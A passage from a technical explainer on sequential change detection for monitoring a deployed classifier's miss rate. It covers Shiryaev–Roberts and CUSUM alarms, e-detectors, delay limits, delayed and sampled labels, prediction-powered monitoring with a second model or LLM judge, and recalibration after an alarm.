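| 6 | Miss | 3.18 | 4.08 | 16.46 |

The recursions also prevent a numerical error. Standard double-precision arithmetic can't represent a positive number below about 5 × 10^−324, and the Simple Jumper's capital gets that small after roughly 190,000 unshifted cases. When Vovk and colleagues computed the Shiryaev–Roberts sum directly from the stored capital, it began to behave wrongly shortly before the 200,000th case. The recursion needs only the ratio of each capital value to the previous one, so they could reset the capital to 1 every 10,000 cases without changing the result.

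The three alarm rules were about equally fast on the wine data. Vovk and colleagues set the alarm level at 100 for the plain capital, 10,000 for CUSUM and 1 million for Shiryaev–Roberts. The median delays were 55, 55 and 51 red wines with signed residuals from the neural network, and 70, 68 and 64 with those from the random forest.

The results are similar because the change comes after only 1,000 calibration wines. At that point the Simple Jumper's capital is about a fiftieth of a unit and has to grow 5,000-fold to reach 100. The Shiryaev–Roberts sum is typically near 250, so it has to grow about 4,000-fold to reach a million. If the change had come after 10,000 white wines, the plain rule would have been much slower.

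### Why the average run length is at least the alarm level

A Shiryaev–Roberts alarm at level c has an average run length of at least c. The proof follows the gambler's dollars. Let N be the case at which the alarm sounds, and suppose that there is nothing to detect. If N has an infinite expected value, the claim is true. Otherwise, consider the dollar that she puts in just before case j. She puts it in only if the alarm has not yet sounded, which depends only on cases before j. From then on it is in a fair or unfavourable game, so its expected value when the alarm sounds is at most 1. Adding up over all j gives

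E[ψ_N] ≤ P(N ≥ 1) + P(N ≥ 2) + P(N ≥ 3) + … = E[N].

The right-hand side is the expected number of dollars she has put in. When the alarm sounds, ψ_N is at least c, so c ≤ E[ψ_N] ≤ E[N].

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, turn this argument into a definition. An e-detector is a non-negative process whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected stopping time, as long as nothing has changed. Raising an alarm when an e-detector reaches c therefore gives an average run length of at least c. Both the sum and the maximum of e-processes started at successive cases are e-detectors. The cases need not be independent or come from one distribution, so the method works with the bets on bounded losses and with conformal test martingales.

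At the same level, CUSUM never raises an alarm before Shiryaev–Roberts does, because a maximum of non-negative numbers is at most their sum. CUSUM therefore has the same guarantee, but it can be very loose for CUSUM. Shin and colleagues give the extreme case of a gambler who never bets. Her Shiryaev–Roberts sum grows by 1 per case and reaches c after c cases, while her CUSUM statistic stays at 1. They recommend Shiryaev–Roberts when the operator relies on the general guarantee, and CUSUM when the operator knows enough about the healthy system to justify a lower level.

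One example applies the method to the points difference in each Cleveland Cavaliers basketball game from 2010 to 2018. The null hypothesis was that the team's average difference was −1 or worse, and the alarm level was set for an average run length of at least 1,000 games. The alarm sounded during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned. The only assumption about the distribution was that no game ends with a difference of more than 80 points.

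### How widely run lengths spread

The time to a false alarm can vary widely around the average run length. Vovk and colleagues ran the Simple Jumper with Shiryaev–Roberts at a level of 1 million on 100,000 simulated streams without a change. The mean run length was 1.125 million cases, slightly above the target of 1 million because the statistic overshoots the level. The median was only 0.78 million, and the middle half of the runs lasted between 0.32 and 1.56 million cases.

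These figures match an exponential distribution with the same mean almost exactly, so a false alarm is about equally likely at any time, however long the monitor has run without one. An operator can therefore expect some false alarms early on. Saha and Ramdas (2026) show in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* that, with an e-detector at level A, the chance of a false alarm within the first m cases is at most m/A. The bound holds because, if the process is stopped at the alarm or at case m, whichever comes first, its expected value is at most m, and its value is at least A whenever the alarm has sounded. With a level of 1 million, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100,000 cases is at most 10%.

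Simulation often allows a much lower level. By this bound, a 1% chance of a false alarm within a million cases would require a level of 100 million. For CUSUM with the Simple Jumper, Vovk and colleagues found by simulation that 400,000 is enough. They needed no knowledge of the data to simulate a stream with no shift, because conformal p-values are uniform for every exchangeable stream.

A fixed level chosen for a million cases is higher than necessary at the beginning, so Vovk and colleagues also tried a rising level, with an alarm when the CUSUM statistic at case n reaches 4n. This too kept the chance of a false alarm within a million cases below 1%. The rising level is lower than the fixed one for only the first 100,000 cases. If the change comes within roughly the first 900 cases, waiting for the plain capital to reach 100 usually detects it faster than either level.

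### Why a lifetime guarantee slows the detection of late changes

No monitor can both limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm and keep its delay bounded for late changes. Suppose the lifetime false-alarm probability is 5% and the cases after launch are split into windows of 400. If the system stays at a 15% miss rate, the chances that the alarm sounds in each window add up to at most 5%, so they must fall towards zero in late windows.

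If the miss rate jumps to 25% at the start of a late window, any particular sequence of 400 outcomes becomes at most (5/3)^400 times as likely as before. The chance of an alarm in the window therefore grows by at most the same factor. This factor is enormous but fixed, while the chance of an alarm without the jump approaches zero for later windows. If the jump comes late enough, the monitor will almost certainly raise no alarm during the window. The same argument works for windows of any length, so no bound on the delay can hold for all change times.

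The gambler can still keep the delay growing very slowly by dividing one unit of money among all the starting points, as PITMonitor does. Shin and colleagues point out that it then typically grows with the logarithm of the time of the change. Saha and Ramdas use stakes proportional to 1/(t(1 + ln t)²), which shrink more slowly than PITMonitor's and leave more money for late changes.

The table compares approximate delays in the sorting example. Each delay is the growth needed to trigger an alarm, on a logarithmic scale, divided by 0.034 per case, counting only the bet that starts at the change. The two monitors with an alarm at 20 have a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most 5%. The last monitor has an average run length of at least a million cases.

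| Monitor | Shift at launch | Shift after 10,000 good cases | Shift after 1 million good cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test from launch, alarm at 20 | 90 | 18,300 | 1.8 million |
| One unit divided among all starts, alarm at 20 | 100 | 510 | 670 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts, alarm at 1 million | 410 | 410 | 410 |

A single test is fastest at detecting a shift that comes at launch, but useless for one that comes much later. Dividing the money is reasonable if a false alarm would be very disruptive, since even after a million cases the delay is only about 260 cases longer than with Shiryaev–Roberts. For a system that will run indefinitely and can tolerate an occasional false alarm, the average run length is a more natural target.

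### The shortest possible delay

However clever the method, a longer average run length means a longer delay. As Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, explain, any procedure with an average run length of at least A has a worst-case average delay of at least about

ln(A)/K,

and the approximation improves as A grows. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distribution after the change from the one before it. It measures how much evidence of the change one case provides on average, and it equals the growth rate of the best possible bet. For miss rates of 25% against 15%,

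K = 0.25 ln(0.25/0.15) + 0.75 ln(0.75/0.85) = 0.034.

CUSUM reaches this limit for large A if the operator knows both distributions. The table gives the limit for three miss rates after the change, each tested against 15%.

| Miss rate after the change | K | Delay for A = 10,000 | Delay for A = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.009 | 1,020 | 1,530 |
| 25% | 0.034 | 270 | 410 |
| 40% | 0.183 | 50 | 75 |

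The delay grows logarithmically as false alarms become rarer, so making them a hundred times rarer lengthens the delay only by half. The size of the shift has a much larger effect. Halving the excess over 15%, from 10 percentage points to 5, nearly quadruples the delay.

The tolerance also slows detection. If the operator wanted an alarm for any rise above 10%, K would be 0.092 for a jump to 25%, and the limit for a run length of a million would be about 150 cases instead of 410. Ignoring harmless drift therefore adds about 260 cases to the limit. An uncertain baseline lowers K further.

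Shin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the worst-case average delay of Shiryaev–Roberts. If the cases after the change are independent draws from one distribution, it is at most

ln(A)/K + V/K² + 1,

where V is the variance of the logarithm of the betting factor. For the jump to 25% and a level of 1 million, this gives about 476 cases. The bound is loose here because it allows for large jumps past the alarm level. One miss can raise the logarithm by only 0.51, and with that fact Wald's identity, a standard result on sums of independent variables, lowers the bound to about 423. The procedure is therefore within about 4% of the limit.

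All this assumes the gambler has chosen the right bet. If she bets on a miss rate of 25% but the true rate after the shift is 20%, her capital grows by only 0.2% per case, and the delay for a level of 1 million rises from about 1,530 cases to 6,800. Shin and colleagues solve this by running several e-detectors with different bets and averaging them. The average is again an e-detector, though the maximum over the bets generally is not. If one of ten equally weighted bets is right, its statistic has to grow ten times as large to raise the average to the same level. That adds about 250 cases at a miss rate of 20% and 68 at 25%, much less than the delay added by a badly wrong bet. Each bet has its own recursion, and the number of bets can grow slowly over time, so the method still takes little computation.

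### Detecting a change from an unknown starting level

The methods above need a limit, such as 15%, to test against. Sometimes the operator has no such limit and wants to know whether the miss rate has changed since launch.

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) begins with a simple method, which computes a confidence sequence for the miss rate and raises an alarm when two of its intervals do not overlap, since no constant rate can lie in both. The lifetime false-alarm probability is at most α, but late changes again take longer to detect. After T good cases, the interval is roughly 1/√T wide, so the average over all cases takes about √T shifted cases to leave it.

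Their main method adds a second confidence sequence that runs backwards in time. After every new case:

1. The software updates the usual forward sequence, which starts with the first case.
2. It computes a backward sequence, which starts with the newest case and works towards the first.
3. It raises an alarm if some interval from the forward sequence does not overlap some interval from the backward one.

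The recent cases now have their own intervals, which the long good period before them cannot dilute. If nothing has changed, the forward sequence and each backward sequence each have a probability of at most α of ever failing. The chance of a false alarm within n cases is therefore at most (n + 1)α. Shekhar and Ramdas show that the average run length is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2, so a target of a million cases requires an α of about 5 in 10 million. Once there are enough cases before the change to estimate the old rate well, the bound on the expected detection delay stops increasing when the change comes later.

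In one simulation, the mean of a normal distribution with unit variance rose from 0 to 0.4 after 800 cases. In the run shown in detail, the alarm came at case 1,264, a delay of 464 cases. The method can also estimate when the change happened by finding the point at which the forward and backward intervals are farthest apart. The paper gives no theoretical guarantee for this estimate, but it was accurate in its simulations.

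For a deployed model, the test compares the upper end of the forward intervals with the lower end of the backward ones, so that only a rise in risk can cause an alarm. On a simple two-class problem, the delay was inversely proportional to the square of the rise in risk, as the theory predicts. The main drawback is computation, because the software builds a new backward sequence after every case. Building one less often reduces the computation but adds some delay.

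Saha and Ramdas's paper of July 2026 applies e-detectors to the same problem. Earlier e-detectors require the user to specify in advance which distributions count as normal and which as changed. The new ones don't, so they are called non-partitioned. For each possible constant miss rate, the software computes a Shiryaev–Roberts sum of bets against that rate, and it raises an alarm when the smallest sum reaches A. If nothing has changed, the true rate is one of the candidates and the smallest sum cannot exceed the sum for that rate, so the average run length is at least A. If the rate jumps from 10% to 25%, no constant rate fits both the old and new cases well, so all the sums grow.

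The main improvement is in the delay. The bound for backward confidence sequences exceeds the theoretical limit by a constant factor and sometimes by logarithmic terms. Saha and Ramdas derive the best possible delay for this problem and prove that, under suitable conditions, their method's delay matches its leading term. Their method can control either the average run length or, with the shrinking stakes described above, the lifetime false-alarm probability. Controlling the lifetime probability is the stricter guarantee, and it adds a term to the delay that grows with the logarithm of the change time.

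These results are asymptotic and require the number of cases before the change to be much larger than ln(A). If the miss rate is 25% from the first case, the stream looks the same as one with no change, and no method of this kind can detect it. For the same reason, the expected delay is infinite under a lifetime guarantee. A monitor that must have a 95% probability of never raising an alarm on a constant 25% stream always has some chance of never raising one after a jump to 25%. Saha and Ramdas therefore bound the delay with high probability instead of bounding its expected value.

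Non-partitioned detectors also respond to improvements and to harmless changes such as a drift from 10% to 13%. They suit systems without an agreed baseline, but they can't replace a tolerance if the operators have one.

### Choosing the level by cost

Wang and Xie describe choosing a procedure as minimising a weight λ times the expected delay, minus the average run length. Taken literally, this objective does not give a usable alarm level for CUSUM. The average run length grows in proportion to the level, while the delay grows only with the level's logarithm, so beyond some point raising the level always improves the objective. Measuring the loss from false alarms per case avoids this problem.

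The following calculation is an illustration, and its inputs do not come from a real system. Let C be the cost of one false alarm, expressed as the number of errors that would be equally bad. Let r be the number of harmful changes per case and d the rise in the error rate that each one causes. With an alarm at level A, false alarms come about once in A cases, and each change goes unnoticed for about ln(A)/K cases. The expected cost per case is then

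C/A + r × d × ln(A)/K.

The derivative with respect to A is −C/A² + r × d/(K × A). Setting it to zero gives the cheapest level:

A = C × K/(r × d).

Suppose that a false alarm in the sorting system is as bad as 100 errors, because staff have to check several hundred items unnecessarily. Suppose that a harmful change happens once in 50,000 cases and raises the miss rate from 10% to 25%, so that d is 0.15. With K = 0.034, the best alarm level is about 1.1 million and the delay is about 410 cases. If a false alarm were ten times as bad, the best level would be ten times as high, but the delay would rise by only 68 cases.

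At the best level, late detection causes about 62 errors per change, while false alarms over the same 50,000 cases do as much harm as about 4 errors. The table shows what happens if the operator misjudges the level by a factor of ten.

| Alarm level | Late detection | False alarms | Total per 50,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113,000 | 52 | 44 | 96 |
| 1.13 million | 62 | 4 | 66 |
| 11.3 million | 72 | 0.4 | 72 |

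A level that is ten times too high raises the total cost by 9%, and one that is ten times too low raises it by 45%. An operator who can only guess how often changes happen should therefore choose a level on the high side.

The formula's figure of one false alarm in A cases assumes the worst case, in which the healthy system's miss rate is always at the 15% limit. At its usual 10%, false alarms are much rarer. For CUSUM, Wang and Xie's argument for bounding the run length can be adapted to this case. At a miss rate of 10%, the betting factor raised to the power of 2.32 has an expected value of 1, so the average run length is at least c^2.32 for an alarm at level c. An alarm level of 1,000 therefore gives an average of at least 9 million cases between false alarms.

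Repeating the cost calculation with this run length gives a level of about 590 and a delay of about 190 cases, less than half the earlier delay. But if the miss rate drifted harmlessly up to 15%, the guaranteed average run length would be only 590 cases. The low level suits a system whose miss rate stays close to 10% until something breaks, and the high level suits one whose miss rate often varies within the tolerance.

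## Monitoring when true outcomes are late, scarce or missing

The detection delays given so far are measured in labelled cases. In practice, the right label may arrive weeks after the system has filed an item, or staff may check only a small random sample of items, or none. Late labels and random samples make the tests slower but do not weaken their false-alarm guarantees. Without labels, the guarantee depends on an assumption about how the data have changed.

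### Labels that arrive late

Suppose the sorting system handles 200 items a day. With an average run length of a million cases, the test needs about 410 labelled cases to detect the jump to 25%, which takes about two days if labels are immediate. If every label takes 30 days, the alarm comes about 32 days after the jump, and a faster test could shorten that delay by about two days at most.

Let n be the number of labelled cases the test needs, L the lag in days, v the number of cases per day and s the share of cases that get a label. The alarm comes after L + n/(s × v) days, during which the system makes v × L + n/s decisions. In the table, extra misses are those beyond the old rate of 10%.

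| Lag | Share labelled | Days to alarm | Items decided | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 2 | 410 | 62 |
| 30 days | All | 32 | 6,410 | 960 |
| None | 5% | 41 | 8,200 | 1,230 |
| 30 days | 5% | 71 | 14,200 | 2,130 |

A test that needs labels is useless if they arrive too late. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated drift in a mental-health classifier, using a detector that triggers when precision falls more than 5% below its baseline. The detector triggered soon after the decline began when labels were immediate, but with the delays of months or years that are realistic for such outcomes, it had not triggered by the end of the simulation. Statistical tests on the three most important input features also found no shift.

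Late labels do more damage when the delay depends on the outcome. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that are only late, which make the estimate lag but leave it otherwise sound, from labels whose arrival depends on the model's decision or on the label itself, which bias the estimate. In the sorting system, people might complain about a misfiled item within days, while correct filings are confirmed only at the end of the month. Early in the month, nearly all the labels would be for misfiled items, and a monitor that used each label on arrival would raise a false alarm. The operator can prevent this by testing cases in the order they were decided, each after the same 30-day wait.

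### Labels for a random sample

The risk test of Podkopaev and Ramdas also works when only some labels arrive, provided that the labelled cases represent the rest. The sorting system's routine labels are unrepresentative because a person labels every deferred item and nobody checks the others. Suppose the system defers half of all items. If 10% of the sets for deferred items miss the right label and 40% of the automatically filed items are wrong, the overall miss rate is 25%, but the rate estimated from the routine labels is only 10%. The operator therefore has to draw a random sample that includes automatically filed items.

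With a 5% sample, the operator can also lower the alarm level, because an average run length of a million labelled cases corresponds to 20 million items, which is probably more than anyone needs. A level of 50,000 still gives an average of at least a million items between false alarms, and it reduces the delay from 410 labelled cases (41 days) to 320 (32 days).

A larger saving is possible if the sampling rate can change. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, studies monitors that stay within a labelling budget while the system is healthy but may label everything once they have grounds for suspicion. Let b be the share of cases labelled in healthy operation, A the alarm level and K the growth rate of the best bet. For small b and large A, any rule that chooses when to label from past labels alone has a worst-case delay of at least about

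ln(A)/K + 1/b.

The added term is the wait for the next label. If a rule checks every hundredth case, 99 cases can pass after a change before there is any evidence of it. For the sorting system with a 5% budget, the bound is about 410 + 20 = 430 items, compared with 8,200 under constant sampling at the same alarm level. It is not yet known whether any rule reaches this bound, but the comparison shows how inefficient constant sampling is after a change.

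### Using a second model to label the rest

Zhang and colleagues' prediction-powered risk monitoring supplements a small sample of true outcomes with labels that a model predicts for the remaining cases. That model can be a larger classifier, a language model or even the monitored model itself.

At each step, the monitor receives n cases with true labels and N without. For every case, the software computes a predicted loss, which treats the second model's label as correct. For the labelled cases it also computes the true loss. The risk estimate for the step is

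η × (average predicted loss of the N unlabelled cases) + (average true loss of the n labelled cases) − η × (average predicted loss of the n labelled cases).

The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the second model. At η = 0, the estimate is the ordinary average over labelled cases.

Suppose a step of the sorting system has one labelled item and 15 unlabelled ones, η is 1, and the second model predicts a miss for three of the 15, so the average predicted loss over the unlabelled items is 0.20. If the labelled item is a miss and the second model predicted it, the estimate is 0.20 + 1 − 1 = 0.20. If the item is a miss and the second model did not predict it, the estimate is 0.20 + 1 − 0 = 1.20. If the second model predicted a miss where there was none, the estimate is 0.20 + 0 − 1 = −0.80. A single estimate can therefore fall below 0 or above 1, which a miss rate cannot, but the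 estimates are correct on average.

The estimate is unbiased because the labelled and unlabelled cases in a step come from the same distribution. The average predicted loss has the same expected value in both groups, so the two averages cancel in expectation and leave the expected true loss. If the true miss rate is 25% and the second model catches only half of the misses, its predictions alone would give a rate of 12.5%, and the labelled cases would add back the other 12.5 points on average. Zhang and colleagues describe their guarantee as free of assumptions. It holds for any second model and any kind of shift, but only if the labelled cases are a random sample of each step. Labels from deferred items alone would not meet this condition.

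The cancellation also requires that η does not depend on the current step's data. Suppose the software looked at the new cases first and set η to 1 when the second model's terms raised the estimate and to 0 when they lowered it. Every estimate would then be at least as high as the average true loss, and the monitor would raise too many false alarms. Zhang and colleagues therefore compute η from earlier steps only. The value that minimises the variance of the estimate is

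η = Cov(true loss, predicted loss) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(predicted loss)],

and the software estimates the covariance and variance from the last 60 steps. If the second model's predictions have nothing to do with the true losses, the covariance is near zero and the method falls back on the labels.

The remaining steps are the same as in the labelled risk test with the mixture bound, except that the software first rescales the estimates to between 0 and 1, as the bound requires.

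### How much the second model helps

Zhang and colleagues used 1 labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per step and allowed a total false-alarm probability of 0.25, a loose standard that permits false alarms for up to one in four healthy systems.

The image experiment monitored a small classifier as its inputs became gradually noisier. A much deeper network trained on the same data supplied the predicted labels. The running risk crossed the limit at step 600, and the alarm came at around step 760, compared with 800 for the test that used true labels alone. In the language-model experiment, a small model answered questions from several benchmarks. From step 200 it received harder questions, which a larger related model had also failed. The running risk crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at around steps 500 and 530.

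The method shortened the delay from 200 steps to 160 on images (20%) and from 250 to 220 on questions (12%). Since each step has 16 cases, the delay was 640 decisions shorter on images and 480 shorter on questions. This improvement is worth having if the second model costs little to run, but the monitor is still slow.

The quality of the second model affects how early the alarm comes. On the questions, the average alarm came at step 509 with the weakest model and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. The delay with GPT-4.1 was about a third shorter than with labels alone. With the weight η fixed at 1, the weakest model's alarm came at step 528, so nearly all of its benefit came from adjusting η.

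An approximate formula from the same paper suggests why the gain is limited. The second model lowers the variance of the estimate but widens its range from [0, 1] to [−η, 1 + η], which loosens the bound. The table shows the formula's results for the sorting system when the miss rate is 25% from the first step, the limit of 15% is known exactly, the error allowance for the lower bound is 0.2, and the second model predicts misses as often as they occur. Each row uses the best fixed λ.

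| Information per step | Variance, relative to one label | Approximate delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| One label | 100% | 81 |
| One label, second model right 81% of the time | 77% | 85 |
| One label, second model right 89% of the time | 54% | 78 |
| One label, second model right 96% of the time | 24% | 64 |
| One label, second model always right | 6% | 53 |
| Two labels | 50% | 50 |
| Sixteen labels | 6% | 22 |

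By this calculation, a second true label per step helps more than a perfect second model, and a mediocre second model slightly delays the alarm. A tighter bound can help just as much, since the bet on misses from the earlier sections would need only about 48 steps with one label each. An operator should therefore first check whether a few more labels can be obtained. Prediction-powered monitoring is most useful when the second model is right well over 90% of the time and labels are expensive, for example because each one takes a specialist an hour.

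Zhang and colleagues also extend the method to streams in which labels arrive only every k-th step. For the steps in between, they use a bound that needs no labels, so the combined test depends on that bound's assumption.

### What a test without labels has to assume

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the missing labels with an error estimator, a second model that predicts from the input how large the monitored model's error will be. The procedure is:

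1. The developers train the error estimator on labelled data.
2. On separate labelled data, they choose a cut-off for the true error and one for the estimated error. Cases above the second cut-off are flagged. The choice maximises the share of high-error cases that get a flag, as long as at most a fifth or so of the flags are wrong.
3. After launch, the software tracks the share of flagged cases with a confidence sequence.
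4. It subtracts the share of false flags found in the labelled data and raises an alarm if the result is too high.

The estimator only has to rank cases roughly by error, which is easier than predicting each error exactly.

For the sorting system, where an item is either a miss or not, the reasoning starts from an identity:

miss rate = flagged share − false flags + overlooked misses.

All four terms are shares of all items. Without labels, the software can measure only the flagged share. Amoukou and colleagues drop the overlooked misses, which can only lower the estimate, and replace the current share of false flags with the share at calibration. The estimate is a lower bound on the miss rate if the average share of false flags since launch is no higher than it was at calibration.

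*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, by Schirmer and colleagues, makes the weaker assumption that the share of false flags rises above its level at calibration by no more than the current share of overlooked misses. By the identity, this is exactly the condition required for the bound when the loss is 0 or 1. The test flags a case when the model's uncertainty, one minus its highest class probability, exceeds a cut-off. Because the paper's models keep adapting to unlabelled inputs, the software recomputes the cut-off on the calibration data after every change to the model.

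Suppose the flags catch 60% of misses at calibration and a fifth of the flags are wrong. The table shows the bound after three shifts, ignoring sampling error. All figures in the table are percentages of items.

| Situation | Flagged | False flags | Overlooked misses | Miss rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 7.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| More items of a kind known to be difficult | 16.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 25 | 15 |
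| A new scanner makes paler images | 18 | 12 | 4 | 10 | 16.5 |
| Some items now belong under another label | 7.5 | 1.5 | 19 | 25 | 6 |

The paler images violate both assumptions. In the calibration data, pale images were mostly damaged documents that the system often got wrong, so the error estimator flags the paler images. The classifier is also less certain about them, although its prediction sets contain the right label as often as before. False flags rise to 12%, above the 1.5% that Amoukou and colleagues allow and the 5.5% that Schirmer and colleagues allow here. The bound reaches 16.5%, and the monitor eventually raises an alarm even though the system still misses the right label only 10% of the time.

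In the last row both assumptions hold, but the monitor misses the harmful change because the items look the same as before and the flags don't change. A better proxy would not help, because a test that uses only inputs has the same data with or without such a concept shift. Its chance of raising an alarm is therefore the same in both cases, so a test that limits false alarms to 5% detects the change at most 5% of the time.

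The second row shows the effect of ignoring overlooked misses. The true miss rate is 25%, but the bound reaches the 15% limit without exceeding it. Amoukou and colleagues therefore prefer a second version, which compares the bound with the share of flagged misses at calibration, 6%, instead of the full miss rate. With the tolerance added, the limit falls to 11% and the alarm sounds. But this version tests whether flagged misses have become more common, not whether all misses have. It could raise an alarm if the flags caught more of the same misses, even though the miss rate had not changed. It also needs the stricter of the two assumptions, since overlooked misses no longer provide any slack.

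### How the label-free tests performed

Amoukou and colleagues trained models on four tabular datasets after removing some cases, such as most of those with a high value of one feature, and then returned those cases after launch. The error estimators were poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in errors, but the second version of the test detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The labelled test, run directly on the estimated errors, detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The set-up was favourable, however, because the errors came from particular groups of cases that an estimator could learn to recognise.

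Harmful shifts between US states and years in census data were harder to detect. The test caught 48% of them, and 2% of its alarms were false. Amoukou and colleagues also checked their assumption, which held for roughly half of the shifts. In the other half, false flags usually rose by less than one percentage point. Such small violations do little harm, but the paler images would raise false flags by 10.5 points.

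Schirmer and colleagues tested image classifiers with several adaptation methods. Under severe noise, the alarm went off within 25 steps for all of them. It did not go off on unshifted images, or on satellite images where the error rate rose but stayed within the tolerance. Their assumption mostly held after the first few steps, but it failed throughout the stream for a model that did not adapt under severe noise. The alarm was justified in that case because the error rate was too high, but without the assumption, nothing limited the chance of a false alarm. That failure matters for systems like the sorting example, which use a fixed model.

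The same paper found that the assumption of Amoukou and colleagues failed in nearly every setting with adapting models, so how often it holds depends on the application. Zhang and colleagues report that the uncertainty-based test raised no alarm before the end of the run in their image experiment. Checking either assumption requires labels from after the shift, which the operator lacks.

### Using inputs to decide when to buy labels

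Using unlabelled inputs to trigger labelling is safer than using them to trigger an alarm. Cao's rule compares the average input in each block of cases with the average at calibration. If the block looks unusual, the monitor requests a label for every case in the next block. The alarm depends only on labels, so the false-alarm guarantee holds even if the trigger is wrong.

Cao tested this on US census data with models trained on Californians. Average inputs in South Dakota and Washington, DC differ from California's by similar amounts, but an income model's error rate rises from 17.1% to 27.8% in South Dakota and falls to 14.9% in DC. With a budget of one label per 500 cases, the trigger led to an alarm after 1,245 to 2,230 cases in the three states tested where the shift was harmful. The best rule based only on past labels took at least 12 times as long.

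Like the label-free tests, the trigger can miss a shift that changes the losses but not the inputs. When Cao made such a change to a travel-time model, the triggered monitor raised no alarm within 200,000 cases in any of 500 runs. The rule based on past labels missed the change in only 2 runs, and a hybrid of the two missed it in 49. The trigger also uses many labels on harmless shifts, and it requested more than 99% of the labels in DC. An operator should therefore always label some cases at random and set a separate cap on the labels the trigger can request.

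### When a language model can supply the labels

A language model can judge whether the system's answer to an item was right, at a small fraction of a specialist's cost, but it is unsafe to treat its verdicts as true labels in the risk test. If the judge accepts half of all misses as correct, a miss rate of 25% looks like 12.5% and the monitor raises no alarm. If it catches every miss but also rejects 10% of correct answers, an acceptable miss rate of 10% looks like 19% and the monitor raises a false alarm. Measuring the baseline with the same judge removes a constant bias, but a shift can change the judge's accuracy along with the system's, especially if both models were trained on similar data and fail on the same new items.

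Within prediction-powered monitoring, a biased judge is safe, because errors in its verdicts affect only the speed of the alarm. This holds under a few conditions:

- People label a random sample at every step, and the sample is not limited to items on which the judge was unsure.
- They decide without seeing the judge's verdict. Otherwise they may adopt its mistakes, and the correction no longer removes them.
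- The same judge, with the same instructions, assesses the labelled and unlabelled items of a step. The operator may switch to another judge between steps, but not after looking at the verdicts for the current one.

Newer language models are probably better judges than GPT-4.1, which dates from 2025. But even a perfect judge would shorten the delay only from 81 steps to 53, according to the calculation for the sorting system, as long as people label one item per step. If people stopped labelling, the alarm would depend entirely on the judge's accuracy on the new data, which the operator could not measure.

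## After an alarm: defer more, recalibrate or retrain

When the alarm sounds in the sorting system, the miss rate has probably been 25% for about 400 items, and 200 more items arrive every day. The operator first decides how the system should treat the next items, then selects cases that represent the new process, chooses between a new threshold and a new model, and restarts the monitor. The tests' guarantees cover only the alarm, so each of these decisions needs its own justification.

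### Deferring more at once

The operator can raise the threshold without new labels, which makes the prediction sets larger and sends more items to a person. Suppose misses have become 2.5 times as frequent, but the score distributions for hits and for misses have not changed. The old threshold, at the 901st calibration score, lies below the highest 10% of the scores. Raising it to the 961st score, below only the highest 4%, would bring the miss rate back to 2.5 × 4% = 10%. But if a new kind of item has appeared and its right labels get extreme scores, the higher threshold may help very little. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's experiment with foggy images, the heaviest fog still caused alarms after they had enlarged the sets.

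Sending every item to a person for a while is safer. It also produces a label for every item, including those the system would have filed itself. The person must be able to choose any label, because limiting the choice to the system's set would hide every miss. At 200 items a day, five days of full deferral yield 1,000 labels. An operator with millions of items a day can't defer everything and has to combine a higher threshold with a random sample for labelling.

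### Finding the cases that came after the change

CUSUM gives a rough estimate of when the change began: the starting point of the bet that reached the alarm level. *Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (2025) shows how to compute a confidence set of possible change times. For each time up to the alarm, the method simulates streams that change at that time, runs the same detector on them, and compares a test statistic from the real stream with its values on the simulated streams. If the alarm came at or after the change, the set contains the true change time with probability at least 1 − α − β, where the user chooses the error allowances α and β.

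This version of the method requires a known distribution before the change and a parametric family after it. A record of hits and misses roughly meets both requirements, since the miss rate was about 10% before the change and is a single unknown number after it. The operator can use the earliest time in the set to decide how far back to recheck items the system has already filed. Cases after the latest time very probably all belong to the new process.

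Vovk and colleagues suggest another way to select data for retraining, by running a conformal test martingale backwards. The test starts with the newest case and works back through older ones. As long as all the cases come from after the change, they are exchangeable and the capital stays low. When the test reaches cases from before the change, their scores differ from those of the newer cases and the capital grows. The operator keeps the cases more recent than the point where the growth began.

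Vovk and colleagues propose this but don't test it. Like the forward test, the backward test detects the change late, so it includes some cases from before the change. It also needs enough recent cases. If the sorting system has handled only 50 items since the change, even the best bets could raise the capital to only about 100.

Old cases in the new sample make the threshold too low. Under the same assumption about scores as before, if a fifth of the sample predates the change, the recalibrated system misses the right label 11.4% of the time instead of 10%. If half of the sample does, the miss rate is 14.3%.

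### Why the cases behind the alarm are a biased sample

Even if the operator knew exactly when the change happened, the cases between the change and the alarm would be a poor sample for setting a new threshold, because the alarm sounds only when they contain many misses. In the bet against a 15% miss rate, a miss adds 0.511 to the logarithm of the capital and a hit subtracts 0.125. A bet that triggers a CUSUM alarm has increased the capital overall, so more than 19.7% of the cases since it started must be misses, whatever the true rate is. Suppose the true rate is 25% and the alarm level is a million. If the alarm comes after 410 cases, about 25% of them were misses, but if it happens to come after only 250, about 28% were.

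The bias is largest after a false alarm. When a healthy system with a 10% miss rate triggers this alarm, the most likely cause is a run of about 170 cases in which a third are misses. A threshold set on those cases to miss 10% would actually miss only about 3%, so the system would defer far more than it needs to.

The remedy is to set the threshold on cases whose labels were not used to raise the alarm. If cases are independent, the distribution of those that arrive after the alarm does not depend on what happened before it. When labels take 30 days, the 6,000 items decided in the 30 days before the alarm also qualify, because their labels had not yet arrived. Earlier cases are still useful for investigating the cause of the alarm and, if data are scarce, for retraining.

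### How many labels a new threshold needs

For a 10% target, the standard deviation of the coverage is about 0.030 with 100 labels and 0.009 with 1,000. The next table shows the effect on the sorting system, assuming that the labelled cases are a random sample of the new process. The chance of exceeding 15% comes from the exact Beta distribution.

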